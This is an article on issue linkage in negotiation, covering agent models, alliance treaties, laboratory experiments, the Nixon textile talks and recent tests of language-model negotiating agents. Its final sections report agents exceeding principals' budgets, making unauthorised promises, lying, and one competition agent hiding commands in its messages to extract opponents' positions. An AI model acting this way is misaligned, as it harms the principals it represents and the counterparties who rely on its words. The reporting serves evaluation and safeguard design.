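Lopes and Coelho describe a similar effect among people, called tracking, in which negotiators demand more when they expect the other side to concede further. Lopes and colleagues warn that rules copied from human practice can be "badly exploited by new agents" if designers don't understand the circumstances the rules suit. They also say that people hide their priorities for fear of giving up their less important issues without getting anything back, which is what happens to sales in the five-issue deal.

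One remedy is for sales to give away less. At a discount factor of 0.99, logistics gains nothing from a two-period stall if sales offers it no more than about 3% of the new issue on top of (1, 1, 0, 0). But such a small concession is unlikely to move an opponent that is really stuck.

Sales could also refuse to add anything after a stall. This would remove the reward for stalling but lose the deals with opponents that will not accept 3.7. Suppose that control over the meetings is worth 1 to sales whether or not the talks succeed, and that delay barely reduces the payoffs. If sales never adds the issue, a bluffing opponent gives in and sales gets 3.7 + 1 = 4.7, while an opponent that means its refusal leaves and sales gets 1. If sales always adds the issue, every opponent stalls and sales gets 3.7. Adding it is better only if more than 27% of opponents would otherwise leave.

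Like a threat, such a policy has to be credible, but once the talks have stalled, sales gets 3.7 by adding the meetings and only 1 by ending the talks. Software has an advantage over people here because a principal can program an agent to keep to the policy. The opponent has to know about the program, though, through a published rule or a record of earlier talks.

Asking for something in return also helps. The departments could trade meeting attendance for part of issue 3, so that logistics still gets a package it prefers but gains less from it. For example, if sales gives up the meetings and takes 80% of issue 3, logistics ends with 5.3 − 1.44 = 3.86 and sales ends with 4.5. At a discount factor of 0.99, a two-period stall then gains logistics only about 0.1, compared with about 1.5 when sales gives up the meetings for almost nothing in return.

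Lopes et al. cite a negotiation textbook that advises human negotiators in a highly polarised impasse to control the number of issues and not add new ones carelessly. The textbook also recommends making proposals more attractive by meeting the other side's needs, which is the aim of the five-issue offer. A designer has to balance these two recommendations without help from the model, which has no penalty for adding an issue.

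### The planned experiment

Lopes and colleagues describe an experiment to measure how often adding an issue prevents an impasse. It uses three types of sales agent. Competitive agents start with optimistic demands and concede in small steps. Creative agents play the four-issue equilibrium strategy. Impasse-avoidance agents start with that strategy too, but switch to the five-issue strategy as soon as the other side rejects their first offer. In each trial, the experimenter gives the logistics agent a random strategy from a library of competitive and problem-solving ones, and randomly decides which agent starts.

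The researchers expected cooperative sales agents (the creative and impasse-avoidance types) to reach fewer impasses and make deals with higher joint benefits than competitive ones. They expected impasse-avoidance agents to reach the fewest impasses and to finish sooner than creative agents. They planned to measure the impasse rate, the number of offers exchanged, how close each deal came to Pareto efficiency, and the joint benefit, which is the sum of the two agents' benefits.

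This design could not reveal the incentive to stall, because the logistics agents take their strategies from a fixed library and cannot learn that a refusal brings a better offer. The impasse rate might therefore be low even for agents that any adaptive opponent would exploit. To reveal the incentive, the experiment would need agents that adjust their strategies over many negotiations.

The measure of joint benefit could also be misleading. If the researchers scaled benefits as in the suits example, the four-issue deal would score 0.65 + 0.65 = 1.30 and the five-issue deal about 1.28. Adding the meetings would appear to lower the joint benefit slightly, even though sales gets the same utility as before and logistics gets 1.6 more. Measuring utilities against a fixed maximum would avoid this.

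The experiment's findings are unclear. According to the abstract of a May 2008 talk, Lopes and colleagues had tested the procedure in an experiment, and the results showed its importance in managing "difficult" negotiations. The abstract gives no numbers, and the conference paper from the same year still describes the experiment as future work. The most likely place for fuller results is *On the Empirical Evaluation of an Interdisciplinary Framework for Automated Negotiation* (Lopes, Novais and Coelho, 2009), though its title refers to the wider framework and not to impasse.

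In dblp's bibliography for *Fernando Lopes 0001*, which runs to 2024, no title after 2008 mentions impasse, and most of the later papers are about electricity markets. A journal article on impasse that the group submitted in 2007 is also missing from the list. Lopes and Coelho (2010) returned to supply chains, using agents that trade concessions among the issues being negotiated. In their paper on concessions from the same year, they still described experiments on their agents' key components as future work.

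## Has linkage produced more agreements among states and among people?

The experiment that Lopes and colleagues planned left no clear results, so much of the evidence on linkage comes from governments and from volunteers in negotiation exercises. Studies of both often merge three questions: whether talks that cover more issues reach agreement more often, whether those agreements are worth more, and whether adding an issue helps once talks have stalled. The answers can differ. Two parties may reach agreement as often with eight issues as with four, yet gain more from the eight-issue agreements. Adding an issue that would have helped at the start may look like weakness after a refusal.

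### Alliance talks from 1815 to 1945

*Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast, 2012) tests whether linkage raises the rate of agreement between governments. It examines military alliance negotiations involving European states between 1860 and 1945, and treats an offer of trade cooperation as the link. Governments usually negotiate alliances and trade separately, so a trade clause in an alliance treaty is probably a deliberate link.

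Most collections of treaties leave out the talks that failed. Poast took the successful negotiations from a database of alliance treaties and found the failed ones in diplomatic histories. In 1877, for example, the British prime minister, Lord Beaconsfield, offered Austria-Hungary money for an alliance against Russia, without success. The full collection covers 308 negotiations from 1815 to 1945, of which 127 (41%) ended without a treaty. Only 20 included an offer of trade or aid, and 12 of those offers concerned trade. Poast counted each negotiation once, however many states took part. The usual method in the field splits talks into pairs of states, which would count a five-state negotiation ten times.

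Poast matched negotiations that included a trade offer with similar ones that did not, and compared how often each group reached agreement. In negotiations from 1860 to 1945, a trade offer raised the probability of agreement by an estimated 36 percentage points.

That figure is probably too high, because offers are more likely to be missing from the data when talks failed. Successful talks leave a treaty that contains the trade clause, whereas an offer in failed talks is recorded only if a historian mentioned it. Suppose the records show ten talks with a trade offer, nine of which succeeded, while 54% of comparable talks without one succeeded. The effect is then 36 points. If historians overlooked three more offers in talks that failed, the success rate with an offer drops to nine in thirteen, and the effect is at most 15 points. Poast allowed for such gaps by calculating the range of effects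 the data could support if some offers were missing. With a few assumptions about the missing offers, the largest possible effect was 23 points, and the true effect could be much smaller.

Governments also choose when to link issues. Some political scientists argue that states add issues to a treaty only when they were likely to agree on the main one anyway, which would make linkage look more effective than it is. If states offered trade only when talks were going badly, linkage would look less effective than it is. Matching removes such differences only where the researcher has measured them. In later work, Poast matched talks on features such as the size of the smallest army, shared borders, the number of states, and whether a major crisis was under way, but not on how far the governments agreed about fighting a war. A roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international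 security, describes war planning as central to Poast's later book on alliance talks. Two governments with compatible war plans would be more likely to sign an alliance, and might also be more willing to add a trade clause to it.

The later work extended the comparison to talks from 1815 to 1859, when a trade offer lowered the probability of agreement by 51 percentage points. Poast had not expected a benefit, because European governments came to accept free-trade agreements only after Britain and France signed one in 1860. Before then, many suspected that British proposals for open trade mainly served Britain. An added issue helps only if it is worth something to the party that needs persuading. In 1816, Spain asked Britain for help against rebellions in its colonies, and Britain demanded that Spain open those colonies to trade. Poast counts this as a trade offer, but for Spain it was a concession,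 which it refused to make.

Both estimates draw on the same 12 trade offers. If six fell in each period, one different outcome would change either estimate by about 17 points. The reversal at 1860 fits the theory, but 12 cases are too few to confirm it. Poast also infers from the rarity of the offers that linkage is burdensome, since voters may dislike the extra clause and officials have to make sure their state complies with it.

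In *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, Poast (2013) studied whether linkage helps states keep an alliance after they have signed it. He looked at buffer states, which lie between two rivals that have recently fought each other. Rivals often invade buffer states, so the allies of these states have good reason to abandon them. According to Poast's dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions were invaded and occupied less often than those in other alliances, and their allies opportunistically broke the terms less often. The theory of pooled enforcement predicts this result, but an ally that trades heavily with a buffer state has a reason to defend it whatever the treaty contains.

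None of this measures how much an agreement is worth to the parties. Davis (2004) came closer in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, with a statistical analysis of American talks with Japan and the European Union over farm trade. Governments opened their farm markets further when there was more linkage. However, Davis inferred the amount of linkage from the institution hosting the talks, so other features of those institutions may explain part of the result.

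### Exercises with more and fewer issues

*Expanding the pie or spoiling the cake?* (Warsitzka, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) pooled many laboratory studies in which people negotiated exercises with different numbers of issues. Across 21,271 negotiations, the number of issues had no detectable effect on how often they ended in impasse.

This is compatible with Poast's result for alliances. Most classroom exercises have a wide zone of agreement, so the parties can reach a deal even with few issues, which leaves few deadlocks for extra issues to resolve. The researchers also fixed the list of issues before the talks began, so the analysis compares long lists with short ones and doesn't test the effect of adding an issue during talks.

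Warsitzka and colleagues also examined joint gains in 38,063 negotiations. The number of issues made no difference up to three, but above three, each additional issue was associated with lower gains. The exercises in the pooled studies differed in other ways too, so experiments that change only the number of issues are better evidence of cause.

Charles Naquin found in 2003 that people who negotiated eight issues earned more together than people who negotiated four, but were less happy about it. The Program on Negotiation describes this as a challenge to the belief that having more issues to trade makes negotiators happier. In a 2010 experiment by Van der Schalk and co-workers, people who negotiated 18 issues with a simulated partner earned more than those who negotiated six. This was to be expected, because the longer exercise offered up to 5,300 points and the shorter one only 1,710.

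Geiger and Hüffmeier (2020), in *“The more, the merrier” or “less is more”?*, tried to separate these effects. Their participants played a construction firm and the future operator of a solar power plant, who had to settle the warranty, delivery date, price and terms of delivery. Some could also add four more issues, such as training and an early-payment discount, and a standard agreement covered any they left out. Talks on eight issues produced higher joint profits than talks on four, but did worse when the researchers scaled up the four-issue results to make them comparable.

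The two measures can favor different lists of issues. Suppose four issues allow a joint profit of 100 and the parties reach 95, while eight issues allow 200 and the parties reach 180. They earn 85 more with the longer list but miss 10% of the possible profit instead of 5%. A principal who cares about money would choose the longer list.

Geiger and Hüffmeier also interviewed 46 people who negotiate sales between businesses. The interviewees said more issues make talks more complex but leave more room for concessions. Sellers liked having more issues, while buyers were unsure.

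In the power-plant exercise, the eight-issue version had twice as many options as the four-issue version, which could also have made the task harder. Warsitzka's (2020) doctoral thesis, *On Solving Puzzles with Numerous Pieces*, therefore reports experiments that compare five issues with nine while keeping the number of options and the available profit the same. Two further nine-issue versions doubled the gains from trading one issue against another, one by adding options and the other by widening the differences in what the parties cared about. The fourth experiment included all four versions.

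| Exercise | Joint profit (points) | Efficiency (1 is best) | Groups of issues with no useful trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five issues | 114,705 | 0.977 | 1.95 |
| Nine issues, same gains available | 110,432 | 0.960 | 4.27 |
| Nine issues, double gains, more options | 215,522 | 0.948 | 4.78 |
| Nine issues, double gains, wider differences | 224,913 | 0.966 | 3.39 |

When the pairs divided the same value over nine issues instead of five, they earned about 4% less. When the extra issues brought new value, they earned almost twice as much but still tended to miss more of the available value. In the version with wider differences, this loss of efficiency was too small to distinguish from chance.

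The last column of the table points to the explanation. People facing many issues sort them into smaller groups and settle each group separately. Suppose a buyer cares most about the delivery date and a seller cares most about the payment date, so each could concede on the other's priority. If they discuss delivery together with packaging, and payment together with the warranty, neither group contains both issues needed for the trade. In another of Warsitzka's experiments, the researchers grouped the issues themselves, sometimes keeping those that could be traded together and sometimes separating them. The grouping mattered more than the number of issues.

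The effect is small and somewhat fragile. In a further experiment with 129 pairs, those negotiating nine issues earned slightly higher profits than those negotiating five, a difference that could easily be chance. When Warsitzka combined this result with two of the other experiments, nine issues reduced the pairs' profits by about 2,450 points on average, or roughly 2%, with an uncertainty range of about 230 to 4,770 points.

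Grouping issues can also help. The thesis describes experiments by Zhang and co-workers in which sorting eight issues by topic led to better deals when the matching issues fell in the same group and worse deals when they didn't. *Structuring success*, an article on two newer experiments, recommends dividing a long list of issues into packages so that people can handle many issues and still trade between them. Whoever draws up the agenda needs some idea of which trades are likely.

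This explanation may not apply to a program that scores whole packages, because it doesn't need to divide the list. But the number of possible packages grows so fast with the number of issues that the program may have to take shortcuts too, and an obvious one is to divide the issues into groups.

### Adding an issue after a refusal

Poast's data record whether someone offered trade during the talks, but not whether the offer came at the opening or after a refusal. The sequence of events is clearer in the American textile talks under Nixon.

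In early 1969, the United States and Japan disagreed about textiles and Okinawa. Textile companies in the American South had helped Nixon win the 1968 election and wanted limits on imports. Japanese textile exporters were important supporters of the prime minister, Eisaku Sato, so he couldn't simply give in. Sato had also promised Okinawa's quick return to Japan and wanted no nuclear weapons there. The United States wanted to keep the right to use its Okinawa bases for them. Musgrave, who worked from White House records and tape recordings, dates Nixon's decision to link the two issues to around May 1969. By then, the National Security Council had concluded that Japan would not give way on either issue alone.

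Kissinger and a private envoy of Sato's worked out a deal in secret. At a summit that November, six months after the issues were linked, Sato accepted the American terms on nuclear weapons and promised to restrain textile exports. Talks had been stuck on both issues.

Sato then met resistance at home, and the promise on textiles took almost two more years to carry out. The White House reminded him that Southern senators could block the treaty returning Okinawa. In August 1971, Nixon put a surtax on imports, and soon afterwards told Japan's foreign minister that October 15 was the last date for a friendly settlement. Japan signed on that day, and the Senate approved the Okinawa treaty on November 10. When it signed, Japan faced the prospect of new trade barriers as well as the link, so the case doesn't establish whether the link alone would have been enough. Trade threats do not always work.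 Musgrave cites research by Michael Tomz that found little support for the idea that creditors get governments to repay their debts by threatening to retaliate in trade.

Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea also exported textiles to the United States, and Washington wanted the same limits from them. In April 1971, Treasury Secretary John Connally suggested threatening to withdraw American forces. Another adviser had suggested offering Taiwan two or three submarines. Nixon ruled out any such link. He and Kissinger were secretly preparing an opening to mainland China, and any change in America's commitment to Taiwan could have upset it. The talks with the three exporters stayed on economic matters, and a settlement had to wait for the one with Japan.

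Comparing Japan, where Nixon linked textiles to security, with Taiwan, where he refused to, is a weak test of whether linkage works, because the Japanese dispute influenced the smaller exporters' talks. The comparison is better evidence about why governments link. Nixon linked the issues where it served the presidency and refused where it endangered a larger plan, and neither choice depended only on how badly the talks were stuck. Washington also wanted Canada to restrain its exports, but it had no security issue to link because it could not credibly threaten to stop defending its neighbour, and Canada never agreed. If other governments choose their links in the same way, the alliance talks in which someone offered trade were probably unusual in ways that Poast could not match on.

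An exercise about the sale of a petrol station comes closest to testing the same situation in a laboratory. Galinsky and co-workers used it in a 2008 study, according to Warsitzka. The seller's lowest price is above the buyer's highest, so they can't agree on price alone. But the buyer will need a manager, and can offer the seller the job. As long as both sides respect their limits, the rate of agreement shows how often people think of a second issue and accept it.

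The power-plant exercise shows that people can rescue a deal by adding an issue, but its designers made sure that a suitable issue existed. Negotiators in a real deadlock don't know whether there is one. To find out how often adding an issue works, researchers would have to let talks stall and then choose at random which pairs may add one. In the exercise, the pairs who could add issues decided for themselves whether to do so, and their talks did not have to stall first.

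## What do language-model agents do when a negotiation stalls?

Using software agents, researchers could easily run an experiment in which they let talks stall and then pick at random who may add an issue, because they can repeat the same negotiation thousands of times. Since 2023 they have run well over 100,000 negotiations between agents built on large language models and measured how often the agents fail to agree, how well they trade one issue against another, and how often they sign a deal that hurts their principal.

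Language-model agents can offer any term they can describe, whereas Faratin and colleagues' agents could add only issues from a list that both sides knew, and PERSUADER looked for new clauses in its memory of past disputes. In the hosting talks, the seller's agent could offer help with the move at a price of 108, even if nobody had listed that issue. If the help costs the seller 5, as in the earlier example, the seller gains 3. But the seller may never have told its agent what the help costs, and if the true cost is 30, the seller loses 22. If the seller has no staff for the job, its agent has promised something the seller can't deliver.

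### How often the agents fail to agree

An early test, *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023), adapted a role-play exercise from negotiation teaching in which several parties settle several issues. Each party has secret scores for the possible outcomes and a minimum total that it will accept. Raising the minimums makes the game harder because it leaves fewer deals that everyone would accept.

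The largest test is a competition that Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. They asked 253 people to write instructions for a negotiating agent, ran all the agents on GPT-4o-mini, a small model now several generations old, and matched every agent with every other, which produced about 120,000 negotiations. The agents bargained over the price of a chair, and over a lease and a job offer that each involved several issues. The agent with the best overall result reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations, which was among the highest rates, so most agents must have failed more than 19% of the time.

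Friendly instructions raised the rate of agreement, whether the talks covered price alone or several issues. In the talks with several issues, friendly agents also earned more points overall, but only because they agreed more often. Vaccaro and colleagues found that friendly agents earned fewer points than the others in talks that ended in a deal. Instructions to be dominant raised points per deal and had no clear effect on the rate of agreement. A friendly tone doesn't change what a lease is worth, so at least some of the failed talks probably had a zone of agreement, as in the human negotiations where a phone call reduced impasses.

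In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine models bargained only over price, for 50 products such as electronics, vehicles and houses. The researchers gave each buyer's agent one of five budgets. For a product that sells for 1,000 and costs the seller 700, the budgets would be 1,200, 1,000, 850, 700 and 560. At 560 no deal is possible, and at 700 only one price works. The researchers counted a deadlock only when the agents used all 30 rounds without a deal or a rejection, so walking away from hopeless talks did not count as one. Deadlocks were most common when a weaker model was the buyer and had a low budget. Often the seller's agent had already stated its lowest price, and the buyer's agent kept asking for less.

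Newer models fail less often, though not always for the same reasons. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models from 2025 on three cases based on business-school exercises: a contractor's quote, a job offer with several terms, and a licence with an upfront payment and a bonus. A deal was possible in every case, and the agents had up to six rounds of messages. The models reached a deal in 78.9% to 96.5% of their talks. The table gives the share of failed talks for some of the models.

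| Model | Failed talks, price only | Failed talks, several issues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.4% | 5.2% |
| Grok 4 | 2.8% | 9.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.3% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 2.4% |

Most of the 13 models failed more often when they had several issues to settle, but GPT-5.2 failed much less often. The cases also differed in other ways, so these results don't isolate the effect of the number of issues. They do suggest that, as with people, having more issues to negotiate doesn't reliably lead to more agreements.

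The rate of agreement is only one measure of how well agents bargain. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested nine models in 2,160 supply-contract negotiations in which the buyer had private information about demand. It compared the results with a theoretical equilibrium that predicts when rational players would agree, what form the contract would take and how they would divide the surplus.

Some talks may fail for reasons unrelated to the terms, and adding an issue can't repair those failures. In *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays* (2026), a study of agents from different organisations, 53 of 72 dialogues (74%) ended in impasse when at least one agent mostly ignored the required message format, compared with 93 of 212 (44%) when both agents nearly always followed it. The two groups also used different models, so the format may not be the cause. In the freight negotiations of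 *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), each model call had a 90-second limit, and a model that used up its two retries forfeited that day's talks.

### Leaving when no deal exists

Besides the price talks in which the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost, two other tests include talks in which the agents should not agree. In *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 13 agents each played 1,800 price negotiations against a program with fixed rules and hidden limits. In some, the two sides' limits did not overlap, and any agreement counted as a failure. When a deal was possible, the strongest models reached one in nearly all of their talks but differed in how much of the surplus they won.

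The other test is a screening case that *PieArena* used to choose its models. A buyer and a seller bargain over a piece of land, and their price limits overlap. But the buyer will accept no limits on how it uses the land, while the seller will sell only if the current use continues. No price can settle this, so the right result is no deal. Of 232 models, 149 walked away in all six runs, and the other 83 (36%) failed to do so at least once. Models that fail often keep haggling over the price, or obscure the conflict in ways that would not pass a legal review.

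Those two responses are among the few direct observations of what language models do when they are stuck. Extra money can't help here, for the same reason a cash offer fails when one side holds a value sacred. Vague wording is worse than a deadlock, because the parties would believe they had agreed and discover the conflict after the sale.

### Trading across the listed issues

Models can trade between issues when someone has listed the issues for them. In another job-offer case from *PieArena*, two copies of the same model bargained with each other, and the researchers measured the joint surplus as a share of the maximum. Two copies of GPT-5 reached 0.960, business students averaged 0.874, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 reached 0.800.

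The researchers then added two private steps before each message. In one, the model summarised the offers so far and estimated what the other side cared about. In the other, it planned which concessions that mattered little to it could be exchanged for valuable ones. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose to 0.903 and Grok 3's rose from 0.854 to 0.962, while GPT-5 had little room to improve and gained almost nothing.

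An agent may know what the other side wants and still concede it for too little. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), agents negotiated a car sale with ten terms, including price, delivery date, warranty and trade-in value. In some talks, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. Their written reasoning showed that they understood the list early on. But when only the seller's agent had it, the seller did worse than with no information and the buyer did better. The seller's agent moved towards what the buyer wanted without asking for enough in return.

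When both agents had the lists, the sum of their utilities rose only from 1.096 to 1.148, on a scale where each agent's ideal deal is worth 1. The final terms depended more on the first price mentioned than on what the parties valued. When Cosentino and colleagues also required agents to name something to give and something to ask for before each offer, individual offers looked more strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient.

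Adding an issue calls for the same skill. An agent that spots a term the other side wants and simply concedes it will behave like the sales agent in the suits example, which gave up the meetings for almost nothing. But the car experiment can't show whether such a concession would save a failing deal, because each agent's no-deal value equaled the value of its worst permitted contract, so almost any agreement was better than none.

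### Terms that nobody listed

The best evidence that a language model can find new terms comes from a January 2026 experiment in which the model was a mediator rather than a negotiator. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) had pairs of people bargain over the sale of a web domain. In one group, the first agreement was final. In the other, GPT-4.1 then interviewed the buyer and seller separately, in confidence, and drafted a new agreement that replaced the first only if both accepted it.

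Only 8 of the 83 agreements in the first group and 12 of the 75 original agreements in the second contained any terms besides the price, but all 75 of the model's proposals did. Most of the proposals covered the timing of payment and the transfer of the domain, and 44 added further promises between the parties. The model left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75. Both people accepted 65 of the proposals (87%). Participants who had the mediator rated their satisfaction at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for the others.

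Part of that difference may come from the attention people got in the interview, which the first group did not have. The domain was also fictional, so nobody had to keep the promises. Still, the acceptance rate is far higher than in earlier systems. According to Yang and Nyarko, Gettinger and co-workers studied 163 pairs who could improve an inefficient deal with negotiation software, and only 21 did. That software used numerical preferences people had entered before the talks, while the language model asked people about their preferences afterwards in ordinary conversation.

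The same method would be harder to apply in a deadlock, because the price is still open. A buyer who needs the domain for a product launch will hide the deadline until the price is fixed, since the seller could use it to hold out for more. After that, the buyer can safely reveal the deadline, and both parties may find that they want a quick transfer.

Agents also offered extra terms in a field trial by the AI company Anthropic. In December 2025, according to *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let agents buy and sell belongings for them, with $100 each to spend. The agents wrote to each other in ordinary language, with no fixed protocol, and made 186 deals. One agent looking for a bicycle offered up to $100 and said it could also trade some Halloween decorations and paintings. A seller's agent asked $75 for an old folding bike, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65 in cash.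 The buyer's agent had offered the trade in its opening post, before any disagreement, and did not need it to reach a deal.

The trial doesn't provide a deadlock rate. Most of the more than 500 items that employees listed did not sell, but some may have gone unsold because nobody wanted them rather than because a negotiation stalled.

None of these experiments tests what happens when an issue is added to stalled talks. They show that language models can propose terms that people accept and that agents will offer goods on top of cash, but not how often either would turn a deadlock into a deal.

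### Why the usual tests cannot show linkage

Most tests fix the list of issues in advance. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), several parties negotiate five issues with four options each. One party's instructions give it 44 points for its favourite option on environmental and noise controls, 26 for its favourite on the retraining and transfer of workers, and up to 10 on each of the other issues. A deal consists of one code per issue, so there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible deals.

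When talks stall, one agent might offer to pay for sound insulation in nearby homes. The offer has no code and earns no points on anyone's score sheet. If another agent accepts a deal because of it, the researchers will record that agent as accepting a low score. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) also uses a fixed set of issues, in talks between a hiring manager and a job candidate, and adds up the scores for each issue.

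Price-only tests are even less suited to showing linkage. The hosting talks had two good rescues: a two-year contract at 78 a year, and help with the move at 108. A price-only test would record the first as a sale below the seller's floor of 100 and the second as a purchase above the buyer's limit of 90. When the limits don't overlap, every price breaks at least one of them, so the test would mark every rescue as an error.

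To score agents on linkage, researchers would need to know how each principal values terms that the agents' instructions leave out. They could write a hidden table of values for many such terms, mark some as impossible to deliver, and let an agent learn an entry only by asking its principal. Yang and Nyarko avoided the problem by asking real people whether they liked the new agreement.

### Deals that hurt the principal

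Agents already make costly mistakes with terms their principals have listed and valued. In price negotiations run by Zhu, Sun and colleagues, the share of over-budget purchases ranged from 0.36% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. Sales below cost ranged from 0.31% for o4-mini to 7.91% for Qwen2.5-7B. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone. The agent bargained the price down from about $1,000 and then committed the buyer to pay $900.

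These mistakes cluster where a deal is hard or impossible to reach. No buyer's agent overspent when its budget was at or above the retail price. With the lowest budget, which was below the seller's cost, Qwen2.5-7B sold at a loss almost 18.5% of the time. Even o4-mini occasionally did so, though only at this budget. Some agents therefore escape a deadlock by breaking their principal's limit, and these deals would count as successes if agents were scored only on completed deals.

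Valuing a package is harder than comparing two prices. In the price-only talks of *PieArena*, almost no agent accepted terms worse than its no-deal outcome. When there were several issues, the rate was 3.2% for GPT-4.1, 3.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.0% for ERNIE 4.5. The extra planning steps raised GPT-4.1's rate to 10.4%. GPT-4.1 scored 5.4% for calculation accuracy, while GPT-5.2 scored 100% and never accepted such terms in multi-issue talks. An agent that can't calculate the value of the listed terms is unlikely to judge a new term well.

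There are examples of unauthorised promises, but these experiments don't measure how often agents make them. According to the blogger dgallitelli, an agent that ran Anthropic's office vending machines tried to hire someone without permission, at less than the minimum wage, and nearly entered an illegal contract for onion futures. In Anthropic's marketplace, two agents arranged for one employee to spend a day with another's dog. One of the agents falsely claimed to have just moved house, but the outing took place as promised.

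The closest thing to a rate is the lie rate in *PieArena*, which used another language model to read the transcripts and flag false statements. It was about 11% for Grok 4, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. A bluff about a rival offer isn't a promise that the principal must keep, but lying still matters when an agent proposes a new term, because the other agent usually has only the proposer's description to judge it by.

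### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to instruct agents to reject deals outside their limits. Zhu, Sun and colleagues gave every agent this instruction, and the error rates above occurred despite it. Ordinary software can enforce a limit more reliably. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* applies the same rules to language models and conventional programs, covering which offers are legal and the direction in which offers can move. The check has to cover the whole package, because a check on price alone would block good linked deals.

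Testing models before use removes the worst performers. After the land sale, *PieArena* put the remaining 149 models through a job negotiation, and only 20 reached a valid deal that left both sides better off than no deal in all six runs. In the main tests, both agents had to write out the final terms in the same structured form so that a program could compare them. Claude Opus 4.5 produced valid output only 68.3% of the time, and it often failed because it added an explanation to otherwise correct terms. If the agents invent an issue, the form also needs a place for terms its designers did not foresee.

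Free text creates another risk because an opponent can hide commands in it. In Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, the agent that won the most value for itself used such commands to make other agents reveal their bargaining positions. The best overall agent had protections against these attacks. An agent also needs these protections when an opponent proposes a new issue, because it has to read the issue's description before it can value the issue.

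Requiring the principal's approval is the most direct protection against an unauthorised promise. Yang and Nyarko gave both people the final decision, and at least one of them turned the model down in 10 of 75 cases. Anthropic's marketplace had no approval step, and Anthropic notes that agents shouldn't operate this way in the real world. Payment records are a weaker substitute. Luitel (2026) points out in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* that Google's system for agent payments tracks the spending but doesn't help when the agent buys something its principal did not approve.
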